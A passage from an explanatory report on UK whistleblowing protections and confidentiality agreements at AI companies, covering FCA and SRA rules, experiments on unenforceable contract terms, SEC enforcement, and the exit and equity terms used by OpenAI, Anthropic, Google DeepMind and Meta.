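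Firms also must not ask workers for certain warranties, such as a promise that the worker knows of nothing that could form the basis of a protected disclosure. For these firms, the rule settles a question that section 43J leaves open.

The rule covers only some firms. When it took effect in September 2016, it applied to banks, building societies and credit unions with assets over £250 million, large insurers under the Solvency II regime, and investment firms that the Prudential Regulation Authority had designated, according to the law firm Allen & Overy. The FCA lets other firms adopt its whistleblowing rules as best practice.

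Developing AI does not make a company subject to the rule. The rule covers a researcher who builds a fraud-detection model as an employee of a bank, but not an AI developer that sells the same model to the bank. The bank has to include the term only in settlement agreements, not in employment contracts or share plans.

The FCA may take action against a firm that breaks the rule. Protect adds that failing to follow the FCA's whistleblowing rules may itself be a reportable concern.

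### Guidance for other employers

An AI company not covered by the FCA rule can consult guidance from Acas, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the government, but none of it requires the company to include a whistleblowing carve-out in its NDAs.

Acas' guidance on NDAs is not binding, and ignoring it carries no penalty in itself. According to the SRA's review, Acas advises employers to use confidentiality clauses only when necessary, not "as a matter of course", and to train managers in their proper use. An employer might consider, for example, whether the information is already public.

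Acas also has a statutory code of practice on settlement agreements, which sets the ten-day period for considering an offer. Tribunals must take the code into account where it is relevant, but an employer isn't liable merely for breaching it. But if an employer puts undue pressure on a worker to sign, a tribunal hearing an ordinary unfair dismissal claim may be able to consider settlement talks that would normally stay confidential. The code deals mainly with how employers make offers rather than the wording of confidentiality clauses.

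The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law in Great Britain, has guidance on confidentiality agreements in discrimination cases. According to the SRA, the Commission recommends that employers pay enough for a worker to get independent advice and, if necessary, seek changes to the agreement. A £250 contribution will often be too little for this. The guidance is not a statutory code, so a tribunal doesn't have to take it into account.

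In its 2015 code of practice on whistleblowing, the government asked employers to make clear that settlement terms do not prevent workers from making disclosures in the public interest. The code was voluntary, and the government's April 2026 guidance for employers is also only advice. Ignoring the guidance could still hurt an employer in a tribunal. A company that gave its staff misleading NDAs may find it harder to use the defence that it took all reasonable steps to stop colleagues from retaliating.

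### A bare clause and one with a carve-out

A poor confidentiality clause may still contain exceptions. Suppose the robotics engineer receives a settlement agreement with this term:

> You must not disclose this agreement, or any information about the Company or your employment, to anyone except your spouse and your legal and tax advisers, or as required by law.

An ordinary reader would think this forbids telling the Health and Safety Executive about the emergency stops. "As required by law" doesn't help much, because whistleblowing law allows workers to go to a regulator but doesn't usually require it. Section 43J may override the clause here, but the engineer can't tell that from reading the clause. A solicitor who drafted the clause would risk breaching the SRA's rules.

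A better agreement would keep the duty of confidentiality and add:

> Nothing in this agreement, or in any other agreement or policy that applies to you, stops you from: (a) making a protected disclosure under Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996, including about something you have already reported; (b) reporting a possible crime to the police, or helping with a criminal investigation or prosecution; (c) reporting a concern to a regulator, or co-operating with one; (d) making any disclosure that the law requires; (e) getting confidential advice or treatment from a lawyer, tax adviser, doctor or counsellor; or (f) saying anything else that the law does not allow an agreement to forbid. You do not have to tell the Company first or ask for its permission. The Company will not cancel or reclaim any payment or shares because you do any of these things.

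Paragraph (a) only repeats a right the engineer already has. Paragraph (c) also allows the engineer to report any concern to a regulator, even if the report turns out not to be a protected disclosure. Such a report would not breach the contract, but the engineer would still need to meet the statutory tests to claim compensation for retaliation.

Paragraph (f) allows for the newer rights to speak about crime, harassment and discrimination, but doesn't explain them. An employer that wants an excepted agreement under those laws will need different wording.

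The carve-out's opening words matter because, if they limit it to one clause, it may not cover a non-disparagement clause or a share plan. The SRA found one ban on any statement that "adversely affects" the business, and warned that wording this wide could deter people even if the NDA had proper exceptions. If the shares come from a parent company, the parent should make the same promise, because the employer may have no power to make it for the parent.

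The carve-out gives the engineer no extra freedom to talk to a journalist, since doing so would still have to meet the strict conditions for going to the press. The term "protected disclosure" also means little to most people, so a short example would help, such as "You can tell the Health and Safety Executive if you believe that our robots are putting people in danger."

### Do these rules reach American lawyers?

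Many AI companies have their headquarters in the US, so a lawyer in California may write the agreement that a researcher signs in London. The SRA's warning notice applies to "everyone we regulate", which generally excludes that lawyer. The lawyer may still be accountable to their state bar. American regulators have also fined companies over some unlawful confidentiality clauses.

Some American lawyers come under the SRA's rules. Its code of conduct for individuals covers registered foreign lawyers, who qualified abroad and have registered with the SRA, usually to become partners in an English law firm. The notice also covers managers and employees of the law firms that the SRA regulates, so it applies to a lawyer who qualified in California but is employed in such a firm's London office.

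The SRA's rules can apply to a solicitor of England and Wales who handles the Californian template, even if they don't apply to the person who wrote it. For example, the AI company's in-house solicitor in London might fill in the researcher's name and send out an NDA that forbids disclosing safety tests "to any person". The SRA's list of ways of dealing with an NDA doesn't mention sending one, but a solicitor who sends an offer for the company is probably negotiating it. If the solicitor knows that British law makes the clause partly void, saying that head office wrote it is a poor defence. A clause choosing Californian law wouldn't clearly help either, because the SRA's concern is whether the NDA gives the researcher the impression that they can't report wrongdoing.

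The solicitor should tell head office to add a carve-out for UK staff. If head office refuses, the safest course is to take no further part in using the document. A solicitor who only gave correct advice that the client then ignored has probably done nothing wrong.

The researcher's own solicitor, if there is one, should explain what the researcher can still disclose and raise any improper clause with the company. If the company's solicitor has committed a serious breach, the researcher's solicitor may have to report it to the SRA. This duty doesn't extend to a Californian lawyer whom the SRA doesn't regulate.

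The biggest gap arises when a company's human resources staff send out the American template themselves. A settlement agreement must go through an independent adviser, but new recruits can sign an employment contract or accept a share award without one. An AI company can therefore have its London staff sign a misleading confidentiality clause without involving any lawyer whom a UK regulator could discipline.

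## Do unenforceable clauses still silence people?

A void clause can still silence a worker who believes it is binding, or who can't afford to find out whether it is. Nobody knows how often this happens to whistleblowers. The best experiments, on tenants and on workers who had promised not to join a competitor, found that void terms did affect people's decisions. The British evidence on NDAs is weaker and comes mostly from people who volunteered it.

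### Why a worker might obey a void clause

The robotics engineer who promised not to tell "anyone" about the company's tests may not know about section 43J. The contract doesn't mention it, and few people expect a company to ask for a promise it can't enforce.

Knowing about the section helps, but an engineer still can't be sure that a report is protected, and even a small risk may be enough to keep someone quiet. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of losing £60,000 of vested shares faces an expected loss of £6,000, and usually gains no money by reporting something that endangers other people.

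Even workers who win at an employment tribunal can face large legal bills, because each side normally pays its own lawyers. In *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, a summary of research for the government, Paterson reports that claimants' legal costs can reach tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds and that only about 4% of whistleblowing claims succeed. The 4% figure understates claimants' chances, since some settle for money before the final hearing, but it is still discouraging for someone deciding whether to speak.

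### Experiments on void terms

The most detailed experiments are in Furth-Matzkin's *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2019). She asked people in Massachusetts to imagine renting a flat in Boston and gave each of them one of three leases at random. One held the landlord liable for damage caused by negligence. Another disclaimed all liability, which Massachusetts law does not allow. The third did not mention liability. The participants then read that the roof had leaked two months after they complained about it, damaging a television that would cost $200 to repair.

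She ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, she asked participants what they would do. In the second, she offered them a $2 bonus for correctly answering whether the landlord had to pay, and let them look it up. In the third, she told half the participants that the landlord had a duty to make repairs and could not disclaim liability for negligence.

| | Lease accepting liability | Silent lease | Lease with void disclaimer |
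|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the damage without contacting the landlord (397 people) | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| Thought the landlord had to pay (105 people) | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Searched the web for the answer (same 105 people) | 66% | 91% | 57% |
| Would pay, with no legal information (405 people, including the next row) | 3% | 13% | 22% |
| Would pay, after receiving legal information | 2% | 3% | 5% |

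The void disclaimer made people more willing to pay and less likely to check whether they had to. Furth-Matzkin emphasises the gap between the void disclaimer and the lease that accepted liability, which is roughly tenfold in the first experiment. For NDAs, the lease that didn't mention liability is a better comparison, because a worker without a gagging clause usually has a contract that doesn't mention whistleblowing. The effect there is smaller, a rise from 16% to 23%. The disclaimer had a much larger effect on what people believed about the law.

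Among people who had read the void disclaimer, only 52% of those who searched the web thought the landlord had to pay, though this was far more than the 6% among those who didn't search. Some of that difference may reflect who chose to search. The third experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who got the legal information. Among people with the void disclaimer, the information cut the share who would pay from 22% to 5%, and raised the share who thought they would probably win in court from 25% to 74%.

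The study involved a broken television, which is very different from a safety scandal. A worker with a career at stake might research the law more carefully than these participants, most of whom spent ten minutes or less, but would also have more to fear. The legal information in the study was also unusually simple. Nobody can truthfully give a worker such a simple assurance about section 43J, because whether the clause binds depends on what the worker says and to whom. Furth-Matzkin also cites earlier work by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, whose participants were reluctant to go to court over a clause even when told to assume its legal basis was questionable.

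Prescott and Starr (2024) found that employees tend to believe that even clearly unenforceable non-compete clauses, which forbid workers to join a competitor, are enforceable, including their own. That belief probably leads them to pass up better jobs, and it makes them think their employer is more likely to sue.

A large field experiment suggests that a clause may have little effect until the employer mentions it. For *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) worked with a finance firm that sent about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters in the United States. Every contract contained an NDA. Some also had a non-compete, either on page seven or displayed prominently on page one. The firm had agreed never to enforce these terms. A competitor then offered work to everyone who had signed. About four weeks later, the first firm reminded the recruiters of their obligations,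 as many employers do when someone leaves.

Before the reminder, the researchers did not detect that the non-competes affected who worked for the competitor. After it, a prominent non-compete cut moves to the competitor by 36%, and one on page seven cut them by 52%. The effect extended to states where non-competes are unenforceable. The prominent clause may have had less effect because it had already put off the more cautious workers. Many workers with the clause on page seven had barely seen it. Half of the recruiters who opened that contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on the page.

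If NDAs work the same way, a whistleblower is most at risk of being silenced when a manager or an exit letter mentions the duty of confidentiality, which could be years after the worker signed. Cowgill and colleagues think their explanation, that workers overlook terms and are unsure about enforcement, may apply to NDAs, but their experiment couldn't test this because every recruiter had signed an NDA. Potential whistleblowers may be even more tempted to obey than the recruiters were, because obeying a gagging clause usually means giving up no income, whereas the recruiters gave up paid work.

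### What British workers report

In 2023 the Legal Services Board asked for evidence on the misuse of NDAs and got 103 responses, according to Legal Futures. City AM's *Legal Services Board shines a light on misuse of NDAs* reports that almost all the individuals who described their own experiences said signing an NDA had "devastating impacts", and some said that fear of retribution or of breaching the terms had damaged their mental health. The Board's *Misuse of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) summary of evidence report* (2024) lists poor public understanding of protected disclosures among its main themes. According to the Law Gazette, one respondent said a solicitor had in effect told them that the money on offer was enough to rule out a tribunal claim, and that they "should probably just move on".

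These accounts show that some people live in fear of breaching their NDAs. They can't show how common this is, because people who were content with their agreements had little reason to write in. The accounts may also leave out some of the most frightened people, since anyone too scared to discuss an NDA with a friend might not describe it to a regulator. Fear of breaching an NDA also doesn't mean that the clause was void. It may be enforceable against someone who wants to tell a newspaper about a manager whose behaviour was unpleasant but lawful.

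The government's own research has a similar weakness. In late 2023, the accounting firm Grant Thornton reviewed 67 publications, held six focus groups and interviewed 14 whistleblowers, eight employers' representatives and 13 representatives of prescribed persons for *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025). Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework* reports that most of the whistleblowers the firm spoke to had not known their legal rights when they blew the whistle, and that those who had known generally found the government's guidance confusing.

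All of those whistleblowers had spoken up anyway, so ignorance of the law doesn't silence everyone. But a study of whistleblowers leaves out the workers who matter most to this question, those who saw wrongdoing and said nothing. Grant Thornton warned that its evidence came largely from people with negative experiences, and drew no overall conclusion about whether the law works. The firm also tried to use a generative AI model to extract information from tribunal judgments issued between 2017 and 2023, but stopped because the results were too inaccurate.

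In November 2025 the employment minister Kate Dearden told Parliament that the whistleblowing framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended" (Parallel Parliament, *Disclosure of Information*, 2025). Her answer was about the framework as a whole, not gagging clauses in particular.

No British study appears to have compared similar workers with and without a void confidentiality clause. Together, the experiments make it likely that such clauses deter some disclosures, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

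### The missing penalty

Section 43J creates no offence and no fine, so an employer risks little by using an overbroad clause, which still silences a worker who believes it is binding.

Furth-Matzkin describes the same incentive among landlords. A court that finds a void term will usually strike it and leave the rest of the contract in force, so the landlord loses very little by including it. In an earlier study, she found at least one unenforceable clause in 73% of a sample of Massachusetts leases. Some landlords may include these clauses deliberately, but others may have no reason to check an old form. The second explanation also fits much of what the SRA found in English law firms.

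Because using a void clause carries no penalty, the courts also rarely see the problem. A worker who obeys such a clause makes no disclosure, suffers no retaliation and so has no claim to bring. The clauses that silence workers most effectively are therefore the least likely to reach a judge, which may be one reason there is so little case law on section 43J. Neither the SRA nor the FCA can fine an ordinary technology company for its NDAs.

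### How the SEC punishes gagging clauses

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish a company for the clause itself. Its Rule 21F-17(a), in force since August 2011, forbids "any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. The ban covers enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such communication.

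The rule is worded more broadly than section 43J, because a term can impede a report without precluding it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) concerned a clause that expressly allowed the shoe retailer's departing staff to report to the SEC but made them give up any whistleblower award, which the SEC pays to some people whose information leads to a successful case. About 148 people signed agreements containing this clause in return for severance pay. The SEC knew of nobody who had stayed silent because of it, and of no attempt by Foot Locker to enforce it. The company still agreed to pay $148,000, or about $1,000 for each person who signed. A British court might well uphold a comparable term under section 43J, since the worker remains free to make the disclosure.

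The investment firm D. E. Shaw agreed to pay $10 million over its agreements with employees. According to the SEC (2023), the firm made new employees promise not to disclose confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the SEC. It also required about 400 departing employees to declare that they had made no complaint to any government agency before it would pay them deferred compensation and other benefits, which were sometimes worth millions of dollars. An employee who had already complained to a regulator could therefore have faced a choice between lying and losing the money.

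In 2017 D. E. Shaw emailed all its staff to say that they could talk to regulators without telling the firm. The SEC still acted against the firm, which didn't put similar language in its employment agreements until 2019, or in its leaving documents until 2023. The SEC's approach makes sense if workers who run into trouble consult their contract rather than an old email. In a survey that Furth-Matzkin cites, 51% of Massachusetts tenants who had had a problem with their rental said they had looked at their lease because of it.

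The rule also protects people who are not employees. J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements with hundreds of clients who had received credits or settlements of more than $1,000. The SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) explains that the agreements let these clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative. The British formula "except as required by law" has much the same flaw, because it does not exempt voluntary reports.

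It is less certain whether such fines change companies' behaviour. Before the D. E. Shaw case, the SEC's largest penalty under this rule alone was $400,000, against the security company Brink's. According to NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC's Enforcement*, at least 10,000 Brink's employees had unlawful clauses in their contracts, so the company paid at most $40 for each. Such a fine is cheap if the clause prevents even one serious report. Foot Locker was still using its clause almost 13 years after the rule took effect. But it began removing the clause in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it and two months after the J.P. Morgan penalty. The timing suggests that large, well-publicised fines may prompt other companies to check their forms, though Foot Locker may have had other reasons.

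All these companies settled, as has happened in every SEC case under its whistleblower-protection rules (Troutman, 2026). No court has therefore decided whether the challenged wording impedes anyone. A company that fought a case like Foot Locker's could argue that a clause expressly allowing reports does not impede them. Enforcement also depends on the SEC's priorities. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) says the Foot Locker case was the first of its kind under SEC chair Paul Atkins, after a significant number under Gary Gensler.

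The rule covers only communications with the SEC about possible breaches of securities law, so it would not cover a report to a British regulator and may not cover a report of a safety failure that misleads no investor. Whistleblowers relied on the rule in a 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements with its staff.

### Compulsory wording

The simplest reform would be to require every employer to include a carve-out for whistleblowing, as the FCA already requires some financial firms to do in settlement agreements. Parliament could extend that duty to employment contracts, stand-alone NDAs and share plans. In Furth-Matzkin's third experiment, a short statement of the law removed most of the void term's effect, which supports this reform.

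The notice would have to be short, name the relevant regulator and give an example to be useful to someone who has never heard of a "protected disclosure". Furth-Matzkin acknowledges the large literature on compulsory notices that people ignore or misunderstand, and her participants had no other paperwork to distract them.

The timing of a carve-out may matter as much as its wording. If Cowgill and colleagues are right that workers overlook clauses when they sign and respond to reminders later, a carve-out deep in a contract will do little by itself. The law could require employers to repeat it in any exit letter or warning that mentions confidentiality. Telling people they are free of a restriction does seem to change what they do. In the last phase of their experiment, the researchers randomly released some recruiters from their non-competes early, and those recruiters were 20% more likely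 to apply for a job with a competitor than those still bound.

Adding a carve-out to a new contract would cost little. Finding and correcting old agreements would cost more, and even a large company can miss some. Foot Locker began replacing its forms in March 2024 but used some of the old ones until June. Sending a single notice to all current and former staff would be cheaper than amending each document, but D. E. Shaw's experience suggests that an email alone works much less well than correcting the contract.

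Employers also reasonably worry that a worker who misreads the carve-out might send trade secrets to a journalist, believing that the law allows it. Stating clearly who may receive disclosures would reduce that risk. The carve-out itself would release nothing that an employer can lawfully keep from a regulator today. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that removing non-competes while keeping NDAs in place made recruiters leak more of the first firm's confidential material. This suggests that employers can sometimes protect secrets with fewer restrictions, but it does not show what would happen if they weakened the NDAs.

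### Fines and a body to impose them

Compulsory wording would need a penalty behind it, or careless employers would ignore it. Fining employers for every void term would go too far, because most broadly worded confidentiality clauses are void for some disclosures, and almost every employer could be fined for a clause that is mostly lawful. It would be fairer to fine employers only for leaving out the required carve-out or for threatening a worker over a report to a regulator. The threat deserves the heavier fine because it is harder to excuse as an oversight, and the reminder in the recruiters' experiment suggests that it may also do more to keep people quiet.

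Some employers would reply that they will pay less to settle disputes if they can't be confident of silence. They would lose no legal right, because they already can't buy silence about protected disclosures. But a void clause is worth something to an employer as long as workers obey it, so offers might fall once workers learn that it is void. Individual workers would bear that loss, including some who never intended to report anything, while the public would get most of the benefit. Banks have had to include a carve-out for protected disclosures in their settlement agreements since 2016, so researchers could test the objection by comparing how banks' settlement payments changed after that date with how other employers' payments changed.

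Somebody would also have to enforce the rule. Tribunals act only when a worker brings a claim, and a worker silenced by a clause won't bring one. Prescribed persons largely have no remit to deal with retaliation, and some of the whistleblowers told Grant Thornton they were surprised to learn this. A public body could instead demand a company's templates and act on them before anyone had lost a job, much as the SEC acted against Foot Locker without evidence that anyone had been deterred. Bills in the House of Lords have proposed an Office of the Whistleblower, which could do this.

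A new office would cost public money and could duplicate what the FCA and the SRA already do. Giving each existing regulator the power to fine employers in its field would be cheaper but would leave gaps. Some of Grant Thornton's sources pointed out that the technology sector has no prescribed person of its own, so it is unclear which regulator would check an AI company's contracts.

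## What secrecy and equity terms have AI companies used?

AI companies rarely publish the contracts they give their staff. Outsiders know about them mostly from leaks, lawsuits and statements companies made after complaints. Most of the known documents are American, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all employ people in London. OpenAI's are the most striking, because OpenAI required departing staff to promise silence to keep equity they had already earned.

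### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Piper as writing that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

OpenAI was then paying staff partly in "units", which gave them a share of its future profits. Under its termination letter, departing staff had to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) within 60 days to keep their vested units. The release also contained a non-disparagement clause.

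Under an ordinary plan, the researcher with £60,000 of vested share units could refuse to sign anything on leaving and still keep the units. Under OpenAI's letter, the researcher would have had to choose between the units and the freedom to criticise the company. An employer that wants silence in a settlement normally offers new money for it, but OpenAI offered only to let people keep equity that had already vested.

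Some departing staff had much less than 60 days to decide. Piper's second report described two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days. In Great Britain, Acas recommends ten days for considering a settlement.

OpenAI could also put pressure on people without cancelling their equity. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could usually sell their units only in tender offers, which the company organised. According to Vox, the founding documents of the company that held staff equity gave OpenAI wide powers to take units back and to keep former employees out of these sales. A former employee excluded from every sale would still own the units but might wait years for any money. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had capped former employees' sales at $2 million in at least two tender offers, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI then said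 it would treat both groups equally.

Vox estimated that a typical departing employee probably had millions of dollars of equity at stake. The best-known case is Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 and refused to sign. The New York Times reported that he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. His refusal shows that the threat didn't silence everyone, but few people would give up that much money to keep a right they might never use.

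Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first report. In the statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that OpenAI had never clawed any back, and that he had not known about the provision. Documents leaked a few days later made his claim not to have known harder to accept. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put leavers' equity at risk. Executives could more plausibly have missed a clause in the company's founding documents than the 60-day condition in the termination letter, which was stated in plain language above the signature of Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer.

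Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, a departing employee with seven days to decide could not know whether the company would carry out its threat.

### What OpenAI changed, and the complaint to the SEC

Later that month OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It promised not to enforce the non-disparagement clauses or the clauses against poaching its staff, and to drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for non-disparagement agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the leaver. In August 2024 Altman said that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former staff, along with its right to cancel vested equity.

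These changes let people criticise OpenAI but did not release anyone from the duty to keep its information confidential. A former employee can now say the company takes safety too lightly. Citing an unpublished test result as evidence could still breach their contract, unless a whistleblowing law protects the disclosure. OpenAI also reorganised its for-profit business in October 2025 and moved staff from the old units to ordinary stock, so the leaked documents may not reflect the terms of newer awards.

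The changes of May 2024 also left open whether OpenAI's contracts had stopped people from going to the authorities. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July 2024 on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, who had already filed a formal complaint with the SEC. The SEC's rules forbid companies from impeding reports to it. A press release from the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), argues that the contracts blocked staff from raising AI safety concerns with federal regulators.

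The whistleblowers objected that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to give up any reward for reporting. The consent rule is the most serious, because asking for permission reveals the whistleblower's identity to the company. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Both accounts could be true, since a company's contracts can contradict its policy.

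Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that he was concerned the agreements "may be stifling" protected disclosures to government regulators. The SEC does not appear to have brought a case against OpenAI since, so nobody has decided whether the contracts broke the rule.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic faced a similar but smaller controversy a few weeks after OpenAI. A post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, alleged that Anthropic had asked some departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, replied there in July 2024 that Anthropic had routinely included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, that this conflicted with its mission, and that it had begun removing the terms in June.

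McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed such a term was free to say so, and he regretted that some of the agreements had been unclear on this point. He said Anthropic would not enforce the term against people who raised safety concerns.

Anthropic had included the terms in severance deals, which pay leavers for signing. Nobody appears to have alleged that Anthropic threatened equity that staff had already earned. A leaver who could afford to turn down the severance pay could therefore keep both their shares and their freedom to speak, whereas OpenAI told its leavers they could not keep both.

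In October 2024 Anthropic put a broader promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities in its models. It promised not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff, former staff or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about the company, and said that any non-disparagement clause it did use would leave people free to reveal that the clause existed. This goes further than section 43J in that it covers public criticism that would not qualify as a protected disclosure. But it covers only safety concerns, and because the policy is not a contract, Anthropic can change it without asking the people who rely on it.

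### Google DeepMind's non-competes

Google DeepMind's UK staff have complained mainly about limits on where they can work next. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that the company used six-month non-compete clauses for some staff who worked on its Gemini models, and clauses of up to a year for some senior researchers. According to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*, some of these people spend the time on "garden leave", on full pay but unable to work elsewhere. One former employee told Business Insider that a year was "forever in AI". Others had thought about moving to California, where non-competes are unenforceable.

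An English court will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests, such as its trade secrets. A one-year non-compete is long in a field where models go out of date within months. Google could argue that the staff concerned know about its unreleased models, and that giving them full pay makes the restriction fairer.

A non-compete can discourage staff from speaking out even though it does not forbid them to, and section 43J does not obviously apply to it. Someone on garden leave remains an employee for up to a year after deciding to go, bound by the employment contract and dependent on the company for a salary. A departing researcher who wants to report a safety problem may wait until the last payment has arrived, by which time the model may be in use. Retaliation is also risky for the employer, because a company that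 dismisses someone in breach of contract usually loses the right to enforce the non-compete.

Staff still leave DeepMind despite the restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks technical staff moves, which suggest that DeepMind now hires about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who leaves, compared with roughly 12 before. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These figures are not specific to the UK, so they can't show whether non-competes slow moves between companies there.

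Fortune links the departures to tighter rules on publishing research. The Financial Times had reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding back generative AI papers it considered strategically important, in some cases for six months. Such rules matter to potential whistleblowers because they leave more facts known only to insiders. If a researcher can no longer publish a finding about a model's weakness, the finding stays confidential and the researcher needs a legal right to disclose it.

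### Equity terms in American filings

OpenAI's equity terms became public through a leak because private companies generally don't have to publish such documents. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are listed on an American stock exchange, so they have to file with the SEC the share plans in which their directors and top executives take part. Listed companies usually file their standard award agreements as well, and anyone can read these filings online.

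Anthropic is moving from the private group to the listed one. It announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public (Anthropic, 2026). The announcement contained nothing about staff equity. But a company normally has to attach its main share plans to the registration statement as exhibits, and the statement must become public before the company starts marketing the shares to investors.

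The terms that matter to a worker in London may be spread across several places and may not use the word "confidentiality". Many American equity plans cancel awards if the company dismisses someone for "cause", which may include breaking a separate confidentiality agreement. Some then cancel vested options as well as unvested ones. A private company may also keep a right to buy back leavers' shares, sometimes for less than they are worth.

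Since December 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to have a "clawback" policy for recovering executives' bonuses if the company has to correct its accounts. The rule concerns financial results and applies only to executives, so a clawback policy among a company's exhibits is not evidence that the company can take a researcher's shares for speaking to a regulator.

Award agreements usually name the law that governs them, often that of Delaware or California, and may send disputes to a particular court or to arbitration. Staff outside the US often receive an appendix with changes for their country, which can override the main text. A UK appendix typically deals with tax and data protection, but a carve-out for protected disclosures would also naturally go there. A company may leave the appendix out of the copy it files, because American investors have little use for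 it. It is even less likely to file the separate confidentiality agreement, which isn't a pay plan. A filed award agreement can therefore show that someone would lose their shares for a breach of confidence without showing what counts as a breach. A worker has reason to ask the company for the appendix, the confidentiality agreement and the plan rules before accepting an award.

### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

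The dispute between Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams shows what can happen when a company enforces a promise of silence against someone in the UK. She worked on public policy, not AI, and left in 2017, when the company was called Facebook. But Meta now develops AI models, and it might ask any departing employee to make the same kind of promise. *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), which opened her lawsuit against Meta in a federal court in California, is the fullest account of the dispute. It gives her side, and Meta disputes much of it.

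Facebook dismissed her on 24 August 2017. She says this was retaliation connected with her manager's sexual harassment of her. Meta told the Californian broadcaster KQED that it fired her for poor performance and "toxic behavior" and that an investigation found her allegations misleading and unfounded. She signed a severance agreement two weeks after her dismissal. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that Meta says she accepted a $780,000 payout. She says she signed under duress, because she had serious health problems and needed the medical cover, and because the company would not otherwise consider repaying more than $300,000 she had spent on its business.

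In the agreement she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff, its products or her departure. The clause allowed some opinions given as part of a later job, but only if they were not disparaging. Facebook promised in return not to issue disparaging statements about her. Any dispute would be heard in private by an arbitrator instead of a judge. Another term barred her from receiving money from a claim that a government agency brought on her behalf. This resembles the waiver of whistleblower awards for which the SEC penalised Foot Locker.

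She also lost 13,167 unvested share units, which she values at about $8 million today. That loss was routine, not a penalty for speaking, but it helps explain why a dismissed employee might feel unable to turn down severance pay.

Wynn-Williams reported Meta to the SEC in April 2024. Her memoir, *Careless People*, was due out on 11 March 2025 in the US and two days later in the UK. On 7 March Meta began arbitration against her and her publishers and asked for an emergency order, which an arbitrator can make before the main case begins. She did not attend the hearing. She says Meta sent the notice to an old email address it knew she didn't use, but delivered the resulting order to her London home within a day.

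The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, found that Meta was likely to win its claim that Wynn-Williams had broken the non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. He could not stop the book, because the publishers had never signed the agreement. But on 12 March he ordered her not to promote it or criticise Meta, and to retract her earlier criticisms as far as she could. The order applied whether or not she believed her statements were true. It exempted anything the severance agreement allowed.

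Meta said it had acted because the book was "false and defamatory". That would be a good reason to sue for defamation, and a court would then have to consider whether the allegations were true. A non-disparagement claim does not raise that question, because a true statement can also disparage a company. Wynn-Williams says that Meta has never brought a defamation claim.

### What Parliament heard, and where the dispute stands

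On 31 March 2025 Gowen refused to lift the order. According to Wynn-Williams, he suggested that she could not hold "informal discussions with legislators in the United States and Europe", because the legislators might repeat the book's claims in public. She gave evidence to a US Senate committee nine days later. Her UK publisher, Pan Macmillan, said in a statement, *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta*, that the order had barred her from any engagement with the UK Parliament.

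The MP Louise Haigh raised the case in the House of Commons in September 2025, during a debate on the Employment Rights Bill. According to Slashdot's *Meta's UK Arbitration 'Threatens to Bankrupt' Facebook Whistleblower, Says Her Lawyer*, which summarises the Guardian's report, Haigh told MPs that Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 (£37,000) each time she breached the order. Meta responded that she had entered the agreement voluntarily and so far had not had to pay anything under it.

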